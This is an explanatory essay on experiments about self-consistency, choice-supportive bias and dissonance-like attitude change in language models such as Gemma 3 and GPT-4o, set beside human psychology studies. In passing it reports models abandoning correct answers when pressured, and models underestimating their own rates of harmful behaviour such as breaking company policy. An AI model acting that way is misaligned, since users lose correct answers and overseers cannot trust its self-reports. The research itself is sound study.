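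In the second turn, Kumaran and colleagues showed the model the question again, with either its first answer or "xx" in place of that answer. They then added advice from a fictional second model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100% in steps of ten. The advice gave the same answer, the opposite answer, or one that was also replaced by "xx". Two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice and six accuracies make 36 versions, and the researchers ran Gemma 3 12B on all of them for each of 2,000 questions. The model's second answer was final.

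Averaged over all versions, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Most of the gap comes from opposing advice, after which the model changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. When the advice agreed with the first answer, the model almost never changed it in either condition. Without advice, it changed none of the visible answers, in what must have been 12,000 runs, and the averages imply that it changed about 12% of the hidden ones.

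When the first answer is hidden, the second turn is little more than a rerun of the question, so it would be misleading to describe the 12% as changes of mind. Kumaran and colleagues treat this condition as a baseline for the same reason, and attribute its changes to sampling and small differences between the prompts. The model drew its answers at temperature 1, without the correction by τ, so in the example above it would pick the more likely option 96.4% of the time. Two independent draws would then disagree about 7% of the time (2 × 0.964 × 0.036).

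The confidence scores are better evidence because they don't depend on the draws. A visible first answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and Risen's artifact can't explain this rise, because the first answer indicates which way the model was leaning equally well in both conditions, and the rise is a difference between them.

Kumaran and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to calculate how much the advice should have changed the model's confidence. A model that is 80% confident in b, and is told that a source with 70% accuracy chose a, should lower its confidence in b to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as it should have after opposing advice, but only about 1.1 times as much after agreeing advice. Even when the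 other model was right only half the time, no better than a coin flip, Gemma 3 12B usually switched to its answer unless its own confidence was above 0.77.

Larger models from the same period also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them, but this effect did not always hold after opposing advice. The table gives the share of answers each model changed after such advice.

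| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

With no advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its hidden answers and 0.7% of its visible ones, so seeing its answer made the model less likely to change it. One contrary opinion almost completely removed this effect. The o1-preview figures come from only 150 questions per version, and OpenAI did not provide the scores needed to calculate that model's confidence. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, followed the advice so erratically that the researchers stopped analyzing it.

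### Loyalty or evidence

Kumaran and colleagues call the effect a choice-supportive bias and attribute it to a drive for self-consistency. They ran three more experiments to rule out simpler explanations.

A model might copy its earlier answer without looking at the question again. To test this, the researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers is even, and in some runs replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the visible answer in 74.5% of these runs, compared with 8.8% when the answer was its own, so it was evidently still reading the question. But the model can answer this question perfectly, and it could correct obvious mistakes yet still copy its answer when it is unsure, as it often is about latitudes.

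Models might also give more weight to anything in the context than to what they learned in training. Kumaran and colleagues invented cities with names of four arbitrary letters and put 400 latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context. The model still changed visible answers less often than hidden ones (17.2% versus 33.2%), which counts against this explanation.

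In the third experiment, which matters most for the claim about self-consistency, the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The effect vanished, and the model switched away from that answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks only to its own answers. However, the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as "unknown", while the main experiment included no such remark about the model's own first answer. Either this remark or the change of ownership could have removed the effect.

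The reliability of a visible answer matters because sticking to that answer can be reasonable. Suppose that on the second turn the model is 60% confident in b, and it treats its earlier answer as a report from a source that is right 75% of the time, which is roughly its real accuracy. Its confidence should then rise to (0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25), or about 82%, a gain of 0.22 that is close to the 0.21 in the experiment. This would still be a mistake, because the earlier answer came from the same weights and the same question and so adds almost no new evidence. But a model can count the same evidence twice without any attachment to its own choices. Kumaran and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that a visible answer may stand in for the evidence behind it.

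One could separate the two explanations by giving both sources the same stated accuracy, say 75%, and changing only whose answer it is said to be. If the model still sticks to its own answers and not to the other model's, the label "your answer" has an effect beyond the evidence.

In the hidden-answer condition, the researchers replaced the model's original answer with "xx" and told the model they had done so. The line "My answer is xx" is rare in conversation, and a model might take the replacement as a hint that something was wrong with the answer. This seems not to have affected Gemma 3 12B, whose average confidence with a hidden answer and no advice was within 0.001 of the Bayesian figure. GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.154 below the Bayesian figure when the answer was hidden and 0.136 above it when the answer was visible. Around half of the difference between GPT-4o's two conditions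 may therefore come from lower confidence after the "xx" prompt. A better control would leave out the first exchange or replace it with an unrelated question of about the same length.

### Newer models and the word "your"

Later experiments vary the label more cleanly, though none repeats the whole design. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested moral judgments, which are closer to attitudes than estimates of latitude are. When a note presented a judgment as the model's own earlier one, GPT-4o committed to it 90% of the time, compared with 29% when the same judgment was presented as a third party's suggestion. The figures were 80% and 36% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 100% and 47% for Qwen-2.5. Removing the word "your" from the note weakened the effect significantly, while removing the words "Note that" did not. The differences were much smaller in five newer models.

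Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested whether models abandon correct answers more often when an opposing argument is labeled as their own. They had each model write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a fresh session, the model answered the question, and if it was right, they showed it the argument and asked again. The argument had either no stated author or a note saying the model itself had written it in an earlier session. The note made all seven models abandon correct answers more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4% for GPT-5.1 and from 64.3% to 83.0% for Qwen3.5-4B, but by only about a point for Gemma 4 26B.

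This is some evidence against the idea that models stand by their choices, because here the label made them less likely to keep the answer they had just given. It fits better with the idea that a model gives extra weight to whatever it believes it produced. However, an argument attributed to an author may simply be more convincing than one without, and Nikeghbal and colleagues did not include a condition in which the note named another model as the author. The note was also misleading, since it didn't mention that the model had been instructed to defend a wrong answer.

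In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested up to 19 models on tasks adapted from human studies and found that models may remember or evaluate options in ways that favor their initial choices. Together, these studies make it likely that the label has a real effect in many models, but the size of the effect varies so much between models that the result for Gemma 3 12B is a poor predictor of the result for any other.

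### The same design for a preference

Brehm studied how much people like things, which questions about latitudes can't measure. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) comes closer by putting simulated people through a version of his experiment. One of them, Sandra, rates household items including a blender and an art print, then has to choose which of the two to take home. The running record that the model works from contains the rating session and a note that she rated both items alike, so she chooses with a memory of her ratings, as the human participants did.

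The method of Kumaran and colleagues would let a researcher measure a model's preferences before a choice without leaving it a memory of the measurement, which Brehm could not do with human participants. The researcher would first ask the model to rate a coffee maker and a blender from 1 to 10, in separate runs that each start with an empty context. The probabilities of the ten ratings give an exact average for each item under that wording, which removes the noise that Chen and Risen worried about. The researcher would also ask which item the model prefers, with the options in both orders, and keep only pairs where the preference is close to even.

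Next, the researcher would toss a coin and write either "I choose the coffee maker" or "I choose the blender" into the context as the model's own reply, then have the model rate both items again. Like Sharot's nonsense strings, the coin makes the recorded choice independent of the model's preference. Because the coin can pick either item, the pairs must be close, so that both replies are on-policy text, meaning text that the model could plausibly have produced itself. If the model preferred the coffee maker 98% of the time, a record of choosing the blender would be out of character, and the model might react to that instead of to the choice.

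Suppose that before any choice, the coffee maker's average rating is 0.1 points above the blender's. The difference is +0.9 after a recorded choice of the coffee maker and −0.7 after a recorded choice of the blender, so each record shifts the difference by 0.8 points toward the item recorded as chosen. Two more conditions would attribute the same choices to another model, described in the same terms. If these gave differences of +0.6 and −0.4, then 0.5 of the 0.8 points would come from seeing that anyone had chosen the item, and only 0.3 from the choice being the model's own. The analysis would treat each pair of items, not each run, as one observation.

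Collecting both the model's stated ratings and the probabilities behind them would be useful, because the two can behave differently. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer factual questions, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to give a user the answer or say "I don't know". The models had not been told about this decision when they rated their confidence. In four models that answered without first writing out any reasoning, confidence calculated from token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Similarly, a stated liking for the coffee maker might reflect the model's readiness to pick it again more than its evaluation of it.

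A choice that expresses a preference can be evidence about the chooser, even though there is no correct answer for it to indicate. In Bem's theory, a person who finds that they picked the coffee maker concludes that they must like coffee makers. A model whose earlier reply contains "I choose the coffee maker" may similarly continue as someone who likes them, particularly if the text so far was compatible with several characters. The double counting that confounds the latitude experiment would then be one of the two main explanations of Brehm's result. A spread in the model's ratings would show that the written record of a choice is enough to produce Brehm's pattern in a system trained on human writing, which includes many examples of people praising things they have already bought. It would not be evidence of discomfort, which Festinger's explanation requires.

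## Whether stating an attitude changes what is done next

Asking people about a behavior in a survey can change that behavior. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman published three experiments in which some people predicted whether they would agree to a request and later received it, while others received the request without making a prediction. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) lists the results.

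| Request | Agreed, with no prediction | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against one's own opinion | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity | 4% | 48% | 31% |

In Sherman's experiments, people's predictions of their own behavior were badly wrong about how people behave when nobody has asked them to predict. But people who had made a prediction mostly did what they had predicted, so Sherman called these errors self-erasing. The experiments were small, with 36, 52 and 91 participants.

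Anyone who saw only the last two columns would conclude that people predict their own behavior quite well. Researchers often check a question about intentions by seeing whether people later do what they said. If stating an intention makes people act on it, the question will pass this check partly because asking it changed what they did. Yamaguchi, in *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生*, calls this the self-generation of predictive validity and adds that it is hard to work out how much of the match comes from the asking.

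In a later experiment, students had a chance to cheat on a take-home quiz. Among those who had not been asked to predict their own behavior, 29% behaved honestly. Among those who had, 59% said they would resist the temptation and 51% did.

### How large the effect is in people

Psychologists now call this the question-behavior effect. Spangenberg and Greenwald pooled 11 studies and found an average correlation of 0.13 between being asked and performing the action. The figure rose to 0.205 when they left out two studies that had found no effect. They excluded an election study because turnout was already 87% among voters who had made no prediction, which left little room for an increase, and a fundraising study because alumni may have resented being questioned by a university that wanted donations. But these were the two largest of the 11 studies, so 0.13 is the safer figure.

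*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests with about 55,000 participants. The average effect of the questions on behavior was 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.30), or 0.15 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished because they found little. If half of people would do something without being asked about it, an effect of 0.24 means that about 61% would do it after being asked whether they will.

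The effect varied widely around this average. Asking people to predict their behavior had an effect of 0.29, while asking about their intentions had an effect of 0.12, which was not reliably different from zero. The effect was 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 in the field. For risky or undesirable behavior, it was close to zero. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the main proposed explanations, such as that a question brings an attitude to mind or makes people uncomfortable about falling short of their standards.

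A review limited to randomized trials of health behavior found an effect of only 0.09, enough to raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 54%. In a commentary, three of its authors, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), point out that the larger review included studies without random assignment and did not formally assess the risk of bias. They also cite two large trials, on cancer screening and organ donation, that found no effect. They suggest that the effect may matter most as a source of error in research, especially in laboratory studies of students. On this evidence, asking probably changes behavior on average, but by much less than in Sherman's charity experiment.

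### What the Solomon design cannot give

In an experiment, asking participants questions before a treatment may change how the treatment works. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design with four randomly assigned groups to detect this. Two groups receive the treatment, and one of these answers questions beforehand. The other two groups do not receive the treatment, and again only one answers questions beforehand. Researchers measure everyone's behavior at the end.

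*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) describes a Norwegian study that used this design to test whether training students as sex educators made them more likely to use condoms themselves. The table shows the share who, six months later, had used a condom the last time they had sex.

| | Questionnaire first | No questionnaire |
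|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | 43% |
| No training | 51% | 52% |

The questionnaire made no difference on its own (51% versus 52%). But training was associated with a 19-point increase among students who had filled it in and a 9-point decrease among those who had not. The Norwegian researchers thought that the questionnaire had prompted students to reflect on their own behavior. This may overinterpret the result, since one group had only 49 students and the pattern was no longer statistically significant after 12 months. In a study of cancer screening among Cherokee women, the apparent effect of health education was instead twice as large among women who had not been interviewed first. McCambridge and colleagues found ten suitable studies and judged them too few and too weak to establish whether such bias is common.

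Even a perfect Solomon experiment would not measure the attitudes of the people who were never asked. In Sherman's singing experiment, which corresponds to the two untreated groups in Solomon's design, 68% of the unasked group agreed to sing. If assignment was random, about 44% of that group would have predicted that they would sing. These percentages are consistent with anywhere from 12% to 76% of the group acting as they would have predicted. The figure is 76% if everyone who would have predicted singing sang, and 12% if everyone who would have predicted refusing sang.

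Asking people about their attitude only after they act doesn't help much, because someone who has just sung the national anthem to a stranger may adjust their stated view of such requests to fit what they did.

### Three copies from one starting point

With a language model, a researcher can learn the attitude and observe the unasked behavior from the same starting point. Suppose that the context describes an assistant that has found a mistake in an invoice it already sent to a customer. The researcher runs three copies of the model from this context:

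- Copy S only states an attitude, by answering yes or no to whether an assistant should always report its own mistakes.
- Copy A only acts. It writes the next message to the customer, which either mentions the mistake or doesn't.
- Copy SA answers the same question as copy S and then writes the message, with the question and its answer still in the context.

The researcher runs each copy many times and measures the effect of asking as the difference between how often copies SA and A report the mistake. Copy S starts from exactly the same state as copy A, so its answers measure the attitude of a model that then acts without having been asked. Solomon's design lacks this measurement. The researcher can also check the procedure by comparing the answers of copies S and SA. These copies are identical until they have answered the question, so if their answers differ by more than sampling noise,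 something has changed between the runs.

The effect of asking has at least two parts, because copy SA has both read a question and answered it. A question about reporting mistakes might make the model more honest by indicating what the researcher is looking for, whatever the model replies. Two more conditions would help separate these effects. In one, the model answers an equally long question about something unrelated, which controls for having answered any question. In the other, the user asks about reporting mistakes but withdraws the question before the model replies.

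The effect of giving an answer is easier to isolate in a model than in people. People who say yes differ from people who say no in other ways, so comparing their behavior does not show what the answer did. All runs of copy SA are identical until the sampler draws the answer. If the answer is a single word, the sampler assigns it at random, as in a randomized experiment, so any difference in behavior between the "yes" and "no" runs is an effect of that word. If the model also explains its answer, the explanations differ too, and the difference in behavior can no longer be attributed to the word alone.

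### Disagreement that comes from sampling alone

Suppose copy S says yes in 80% of runs and copy A reports the mistake in 80% of runs. If a researcher pairs each run of copy S with a random run of copy A, many pairs will look hypocritical even though the two rates are identical. Copy S says yes and copy A stays silent in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2), and copy S says no and copy A reports the mistake in another 16%, so the statement and the act disagree in 32% of pairs.

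This 32% comes from random variation between runs, not from a difference between what the model says and what it does. If the researcher paired runs of copy S with other runs of copy S, the answers to the same question would also disagree 32% of the time. In general, if the model endorses honesty with probability p and acts honestly with probability q, independent pairs disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This is 9.5% when both rates are 95%, and 50% when both are 50%. A model whose responses vary more between runs therefore looks more hypocritical, even if it endorses honesty exactly as often as it acts honestly.

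Pairing individual runs of copy S with individual runs of copy A is meaningless because nothing connects them. Reusing the random draws would not create a real connection, because the two copies are responding to different prompts. The runs measure a rate for each copy, so the researcher should compare those rates. With 100 runs of each copy, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points either way.

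Researchers should compare what a model says with what it does separately for each situation. Suppose a model always endorses honesty in eight of ten situations and always acts honestly in eight, but the two situations where it never endorses honesty are different from the two where it never acts honestly. Both overall rates are 80%, yet the model's words and actions conflict in four of the ten situations. Random variation can't explain these conflicts, because the results are the same in every run.

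Asking for the statement and the action in one conversation produces real pairs, but the model can read its earlier answer and act to match it, so the pairs may agree because the question was asked. The table shows three invented models. Each reports the mistake in 80% of runs when it isn't asked the question, and each says yes to the question in 80% of runs.

| How the answer affects the model | Reports after "yes" | Reports after "no" | Reports overall in copy SA | Acts as it said |
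|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| It always acts as it said | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| It acts more as it said, and asking makes it more honest overall | 98% | 58% | 90% | 87% |

In the second row, asking changes what the model does in many individual runs, but the overall rate stays at 80% because the extra honesty after "yes" and the lost honesty after "no" cancel out. A comparison of overall rates would show no effect of asking, while a test in one conversation would show the model always doing what it said it would. Researchers need to compare copy SA with copy A, and the two kinds of run within copy SA with each other. With 100 runs of each copy, the rise from 80% to 90% in the last row would be barely detectable, because its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either side. With 400 runs of each, the margin would be about 5 points.

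### Stated values and choices in language models

Several recent studies compare models' stated values with their choices, and most measure the two separately. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then posed specific choices, such as whether a self-driving car should swerve and hit one person instead of five. They started each prompt in a fresh context because, they explain, a model in a shared chat often adjusts its answer to match an earlier one, which would bias the result.

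They also compared rates, as recommended in the 32% example. They asked each general question in ten paraphrases and calculated how often the model favored each principle, then did the same for the specific choices. The two rates differed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of this is noise, because random differences don't cancel out when averaged as absolute values. For example, two samples of ten answers from a model with a constant rate of 80% differ by 0.14 on average. Noise of this size doesn't explain most of the gap.

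But some of the questions do not match the choices. One is whether people in general put looks before money when choosing a partner, and in the corresponding task the model plays Peter, who must pick between Veronica and Flora. A model could answer that most people prefer looks and still have Peter choose the richer woman without contradicting itself. LaPiere's letter about Chinese guests in general had a similar problem.

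*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the match between stated values and choices depends on the available answers. The researchers had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. They then derived a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 written dilemmas, presented separately. When the models had to pick a side every time, the match between the rankings varied widely. When the models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract comparisons, the match improved. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed these answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they rarely took a side and so made few choices from which to derive a ranking.

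Mahajan and colleagues removed the randomness from the models' answers, so sampling did not cause mismatches, but this setting can turn a slight preference into an absolute one. A more basic limitation is that choosing an option in a written dilemma is still answering a question, more like a hotel answering a second letter from LaPiere than receiving guests at the front desk.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, come closer to comparing what models say with what they do. They asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure or breaking a company's policy while using its software, and compared the predictions with the rates measured in nine behavioral tests. The predictions and the behavior must have come from separate contexts, because each measured rate summarizes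 many runs. They also estimated how well a perfect predictor could score given the noise in the measured rates, and excluded cases that were too noisy to be informative.

In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' predictions about themselves had almost no relation to their behavior, with an average correlation of 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but they did just as well (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general". On harmful behaviors, they predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Sherman's participants were also too optimistic about their own conduct, but their conduct then moved toward their predictions. Blandfort and Pawar's design cannot show whether a model's behavior would do the same, because the model never acts with its prediction in the context.

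### The comparison nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have compared copy A, which only acts, with copy SA, which states its attitude before acting in the same situation. Two studies use parts of this design. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, randomly assigned separate sessions to different versions of legal scenarios, partly because a model that sees the versions side by side can make its answers look consistent. Separate sessions prevent this, but the study examined judgments about negligence, consent and contracts, not how a statement affects an action. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) examines the order of questions and also leaves out the action.

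Mahajan and colleagues came closest to making the missing comparison. They put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt, the instructions at the start of the context, and ran the dilemmas again. If a visible statement made models act on it, their choices should have matched the ranking more closely. The match improved for a few models but worsened for many, and it worsened consistently in the Claude models. However, a ranked list in the instructions is very different from a reply the model has just given. The list summarizes many comparisons, and 16 ordered values may be hard to apply to any one dilemma. The result is evidence against the idea that any record of a model's values brings its choices into line, but we can infer little from it about copy SA.

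The effect of a model's own reply is clearer when the next step is another answer. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the context as the model's reply to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to a different question about the same subject. Both versions of the context contained the first question and differed by exactly one token, so the experiment separates the effect of the answer from the effect of having been asked. The first answer influenced the second in all 22 models tested, even though nothing in the conversation called for consistency. The experiment corresponds to comparing the "yes" and "no" runs of copy SA, with a second judgment in place of the action.

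Armstrong also found a pattern in each model's internal activity that carried most of this influence. Removing the pattern left at most 17% of the influence. In 16 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, at least 90% of the answers to questions asked on their own stayed the same after the removal. This suggests that a model's attitude is at least partly separate from the influence of its earlier answers. The three-copy design relies on this separation when it uses copy S to measure the attitude behind copy A's behavior.

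If copy SA were more honest than copy A, the result would resemble Sherman's, but the cause might differ. The model would have its exact words in its context when it acted, while Sherman's participants had to remember theirs. The effect in people shrinks as the delay between question and behavior grows, though some studies have found it up to a year later. A model's statement stays the same however much time passes. Researchers could add increasing amounts of unrelated text between the statement and the action, but that would test how well the model uses distant text, which may not work like human forgetting.

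## Attitude change in 900 runs of GPT-4o writing about Putin

People sometimes adopt an attitude because they have just acted in line with it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had it write essays for or against the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and then asked what it thought of him.

### Arguing against one's own view

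The procedure comes from research on people, where psychologists call it induced compliance. A researcher gets people to argue against their own view, then measures whether their view has moved toward the position they argued for. For example, a student who opposes higher tuition fees might write an essay in favor of them, supposedly to help a university committee that is considering an increase.

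In the first experiments, researchers paid people to act against their attitudes, and those who received little money changed their attitudes more than those who received a lot. According to Festinger's theory, a large payment is enough reason to argue the other side, so it leaves no conflict to resolve. Later researchers varied choice instead of money. They reminded some participants that taking part was voluntary and told the others to write. Participants who were reminded they had a choice can't explain their essay by saying they were told to write it, so they should feel more discomfort and move further toward what they wrote.

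Bem's self-perception theory, also a rival explanation of Brehm's free-choice experiment, makes the same prediction without assuming any discomfort. People treat an essay they chose to write as better evidence of what they think than one they had to write. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, psychologists eventually accepted both theories, using self-perception to explain cases where a person's attitude is vague and dissonance to explain cases where the act clearly contradicts the attitude.

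The effect of choice was a textbook finding, but the studies behind it were small, often with around 20 people per group. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) modeled a much larger test on an experiment Croyle and Cooper published in 1983. In the original, 30 students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus wrote essays about it, ten in each of three groups. The effect of choice, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups), was 2.40. Two reviews of induced compliance had put the typical effect at 0.81 and 0.51.

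The new test had 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Each participant wrote either an essay against their own view, under high or low choice, or a neutral essay under high choice. Those who argued against their own view ended up with significantly different attitudes from those who wrote the neutral essay. But attitudes did not differ significantly between high and low choice, even when the researchers changed which data they excluded and how they measured attitudes.

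Arguing the other side probably does change people's attitudes, perhaps because they think of arguments they hadn't considered, but offering them a choice made no detectable difference. Some psychologists think the procedure is too narrow a test. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* looks for evidence outside the laboratory, in studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing. Sleegers (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answers commentators on the replication and finds that underpowered studies are common throughout dissonance research. Choice could still affect people's attitudes, but after this replication there is little reason to expect a large effect from having people write an essay and briefly telling them they are free to choose.

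### Six kinds of conversation

Lehr and colleagues began with 150 conversations. In 100 of them, they told GPT-4o that they were collecting essays about Putin for a future study and that it could freely choose whether to argue that he was a good or a bad leader. They added that they already had some essays of one kind and needed more of the other. They requested positive essays in half of these conversations and negative essays in the other half. In the remaining 50 conversations, the model wrote about the normal distribution, or bell curve.

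The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, covering his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They told it to give its "true perceptions" and not to base its answers on the earlier task. They asked each question in a separate branch by editing an earlier message in ChatGPT and continuing from there, so GPT-4o's context for each question contained the essay but none of its other ratings.

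In pilot studies, ratings drifted between accounts and between days. The researchers therefore collected the conversations in sets, with one from each condition on the same account and day, so that any drift would affect all conditions about equally. They also turned off ChatGPT's memory feature.

GPT-4o rated Putin much more favorably after writing a positive essay about him than after writing a negative one (d = 3.775). Compared with the essay on the normal distribution, the positive essay raised ratings by d = 2.164 and the negative essay lowered them by d = 1.795.

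The attitude change could simply be what Lehr and colleagues call a context window effect, in which a model with 600 words of praise for Putin in its context is likely to produce more praise. They reasoned that this effect should be the same whether or not the model had chosen its essay, and they expected choice to make no difference.

Their second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half repeated the wording about free choice. In the other half, the researchers told GPT-4o that it "must" write the essay and added "I insist". The table gives GPT-4o's average rating of Putin, standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the whole study.

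| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| On the normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |
| Gap between "for" and "against" | 1.759 | 2.322 |
| The same gap as d | 3.229 | 4.179 |

Offering a choice widened the gap by 0.563, or about a third, and strengthened the effects of positive and negative essays about equally once we account for a general rise in ratings. Choice raised ratings by 0.395 after a positive essay and lowered them by 0.168 after a negative one, but it also raised them by 0.105 after the essay on the normal distribution. After we subtract this general rise, choice added 0.290 to the effect of a positive essay and 0.273 to the effect of a negative one.

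About three quarters of the gap appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice about which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this part may be a context window effect, so their case for something more humanlike depends on the remaining quarter.

GPT-4o may have written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, and then been persuaded by them. To test this, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 Putin essays on clarity, on how satisfying a like-minded reader would find them, and on two measures of how favorable they were to Putin. Some ratings differed slightly between conditions, but adjusting for all four reduced the 0.563 only to 0.528. Large differences in quality are therefore an unlikely explanation. Subtler differences could still matter, because average clarity was between 6.87 and 6.97 out of 7 in every condition, too close to the maximum for the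 ratings to reveal much difference.

Lehr and colleagues also report twelve pilot studies. Most were consistent with the main result, but a few did not support it as clearly, particularly those with weaker wording about choice.

### The exchange over what the runs show

The preprint's title referred to "cognitive consistency", which Lehr and colleagues changed to "cognitive dissonance" for the version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They describe GPT-4o as showing a functional analog of humanlike selfhood. They argue that an effect of choice requires someone who chose. All the main theories of consistency in people involve a self whose attitudes and actions have to fit together, so they conclude that a system that responds to choice must contain at least a point of reference that works like a self. They add that this doesn't make GPT-4o conscious, and that it may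 behave as if it had a humanlike self without having one.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object to both words in the label "cognitive dissonance". Against "cognitive", they argue that every effect of a prompt on a language model passes through the context window, so the context window is not a rival hypothesis to selfhood. Selfhood is a proposal at a different level, about why this particular wording had this particular effect. But models respond strongly to many arbitrary changes, including changes in prompt formatting, and nobody explains those responses by a sense of self. Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that the response to choice is any different.

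They object to "dissonant" because dissonance would require the model to distinguish between text it wrote and text the user supplied. In their view it doesn't meaningfully do so, because all text enters the same context and influences what follows. To show this, they repeated the first Putin study three times, comparing essays the model wrote with finished essays the user pasted into the message. They did this first in the chat interface, then through OpenAI's programming interface, and then with the whole exchange in a single block of text labeled as either the user's or the model's. Each time, the ratings shifted in the direction of the essay, whoever had written it.

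Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, deny that they treated the model as a person. They point out that their article described mimicry of human dissonance and stated that the results do not indicate sentience. They also argue that their new data invalidate Cummins and colleagues' evidence, and they maintain that GPT-4o's dissonance is "both irrational and alarmingly humanlike".

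The experiments by Cummins and colleagues are good evidence that an essay can sway a model that didn't write it. But this mainly concerns the three quarters of the gap that Lehr and colleagues had already attributed, at least tentatively, to context. Cummins and colleagues never varied the wording about choice, so their runs can't explain the other quarter. Attitudes shifted in both authorship conditions, but the shifts may not have been equally large.

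Their claim about authorship is also too strong. In a chat, all the text goes into one context, including markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and a model can respond to these markers as it does to any other words. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that a note attributing an argument to the model itself made all seven of their models more likely to give up a correct answer.

The claim that authorship makes no difference is about what models do, so new data could refute it. More runs with the same prompts could not refute the other objection, that a self is not the best explanation, because Cummins and colleagues could accept every rating in the 900 conversations and still hold that view.

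### Resemblance and mechanism

Lehr and colleagues designed their second study on the mistaken assumption that a context window effect would not depend on whether GPT-4o was given a choice. The phrases "you can freely choose" and "I insist" are also part of the context. Training text includes many people who volunteer an opinion and stand by it, and others who say what their boss told them to say and drop it afterward. A model that has learned to continue such text should give more weight to a freely chosen essay when it predicts what the writer will say next. This would produce the result in the table even if the model had no drive toward consistency and felt no discomfort.

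The objection about levels also applies to the argument against an analog of selfhood, though. Everything a person does passes through their neurons, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that people feel dissonance. Likewise, if the context is only the substrate, "it's all context" isn't evidence against such an analog. Whether one exists depends on what the model does internally with the words about choice, which ratings alone don't show.

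Human research had the same problem. Festinger's and Bem's theories both predict an effect of choice, so attitude change alone couldn't show which was right. Psychologists had to test separately for the discomfort Festinger proposed, such as by measuring arousal or giving people something else to blame it on. Similar behavior is even weaker evidence that people and language models share a mechanism, because they aren't built alike the way human brains are.

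The effect also resembles human dissonance less than it seems to. Induced compliance requires an essay that goes against the writer's attitude. In the first pilot study, after writing about the normal distribution, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership at 3.98 when ordered to write and 3.97 when given a choice, on a scale where 4 meant neither good nor bad. It had no clear attitude for either essay to contradict. Under the division between the two theories, self-perception would explain this case rather than dissonance.

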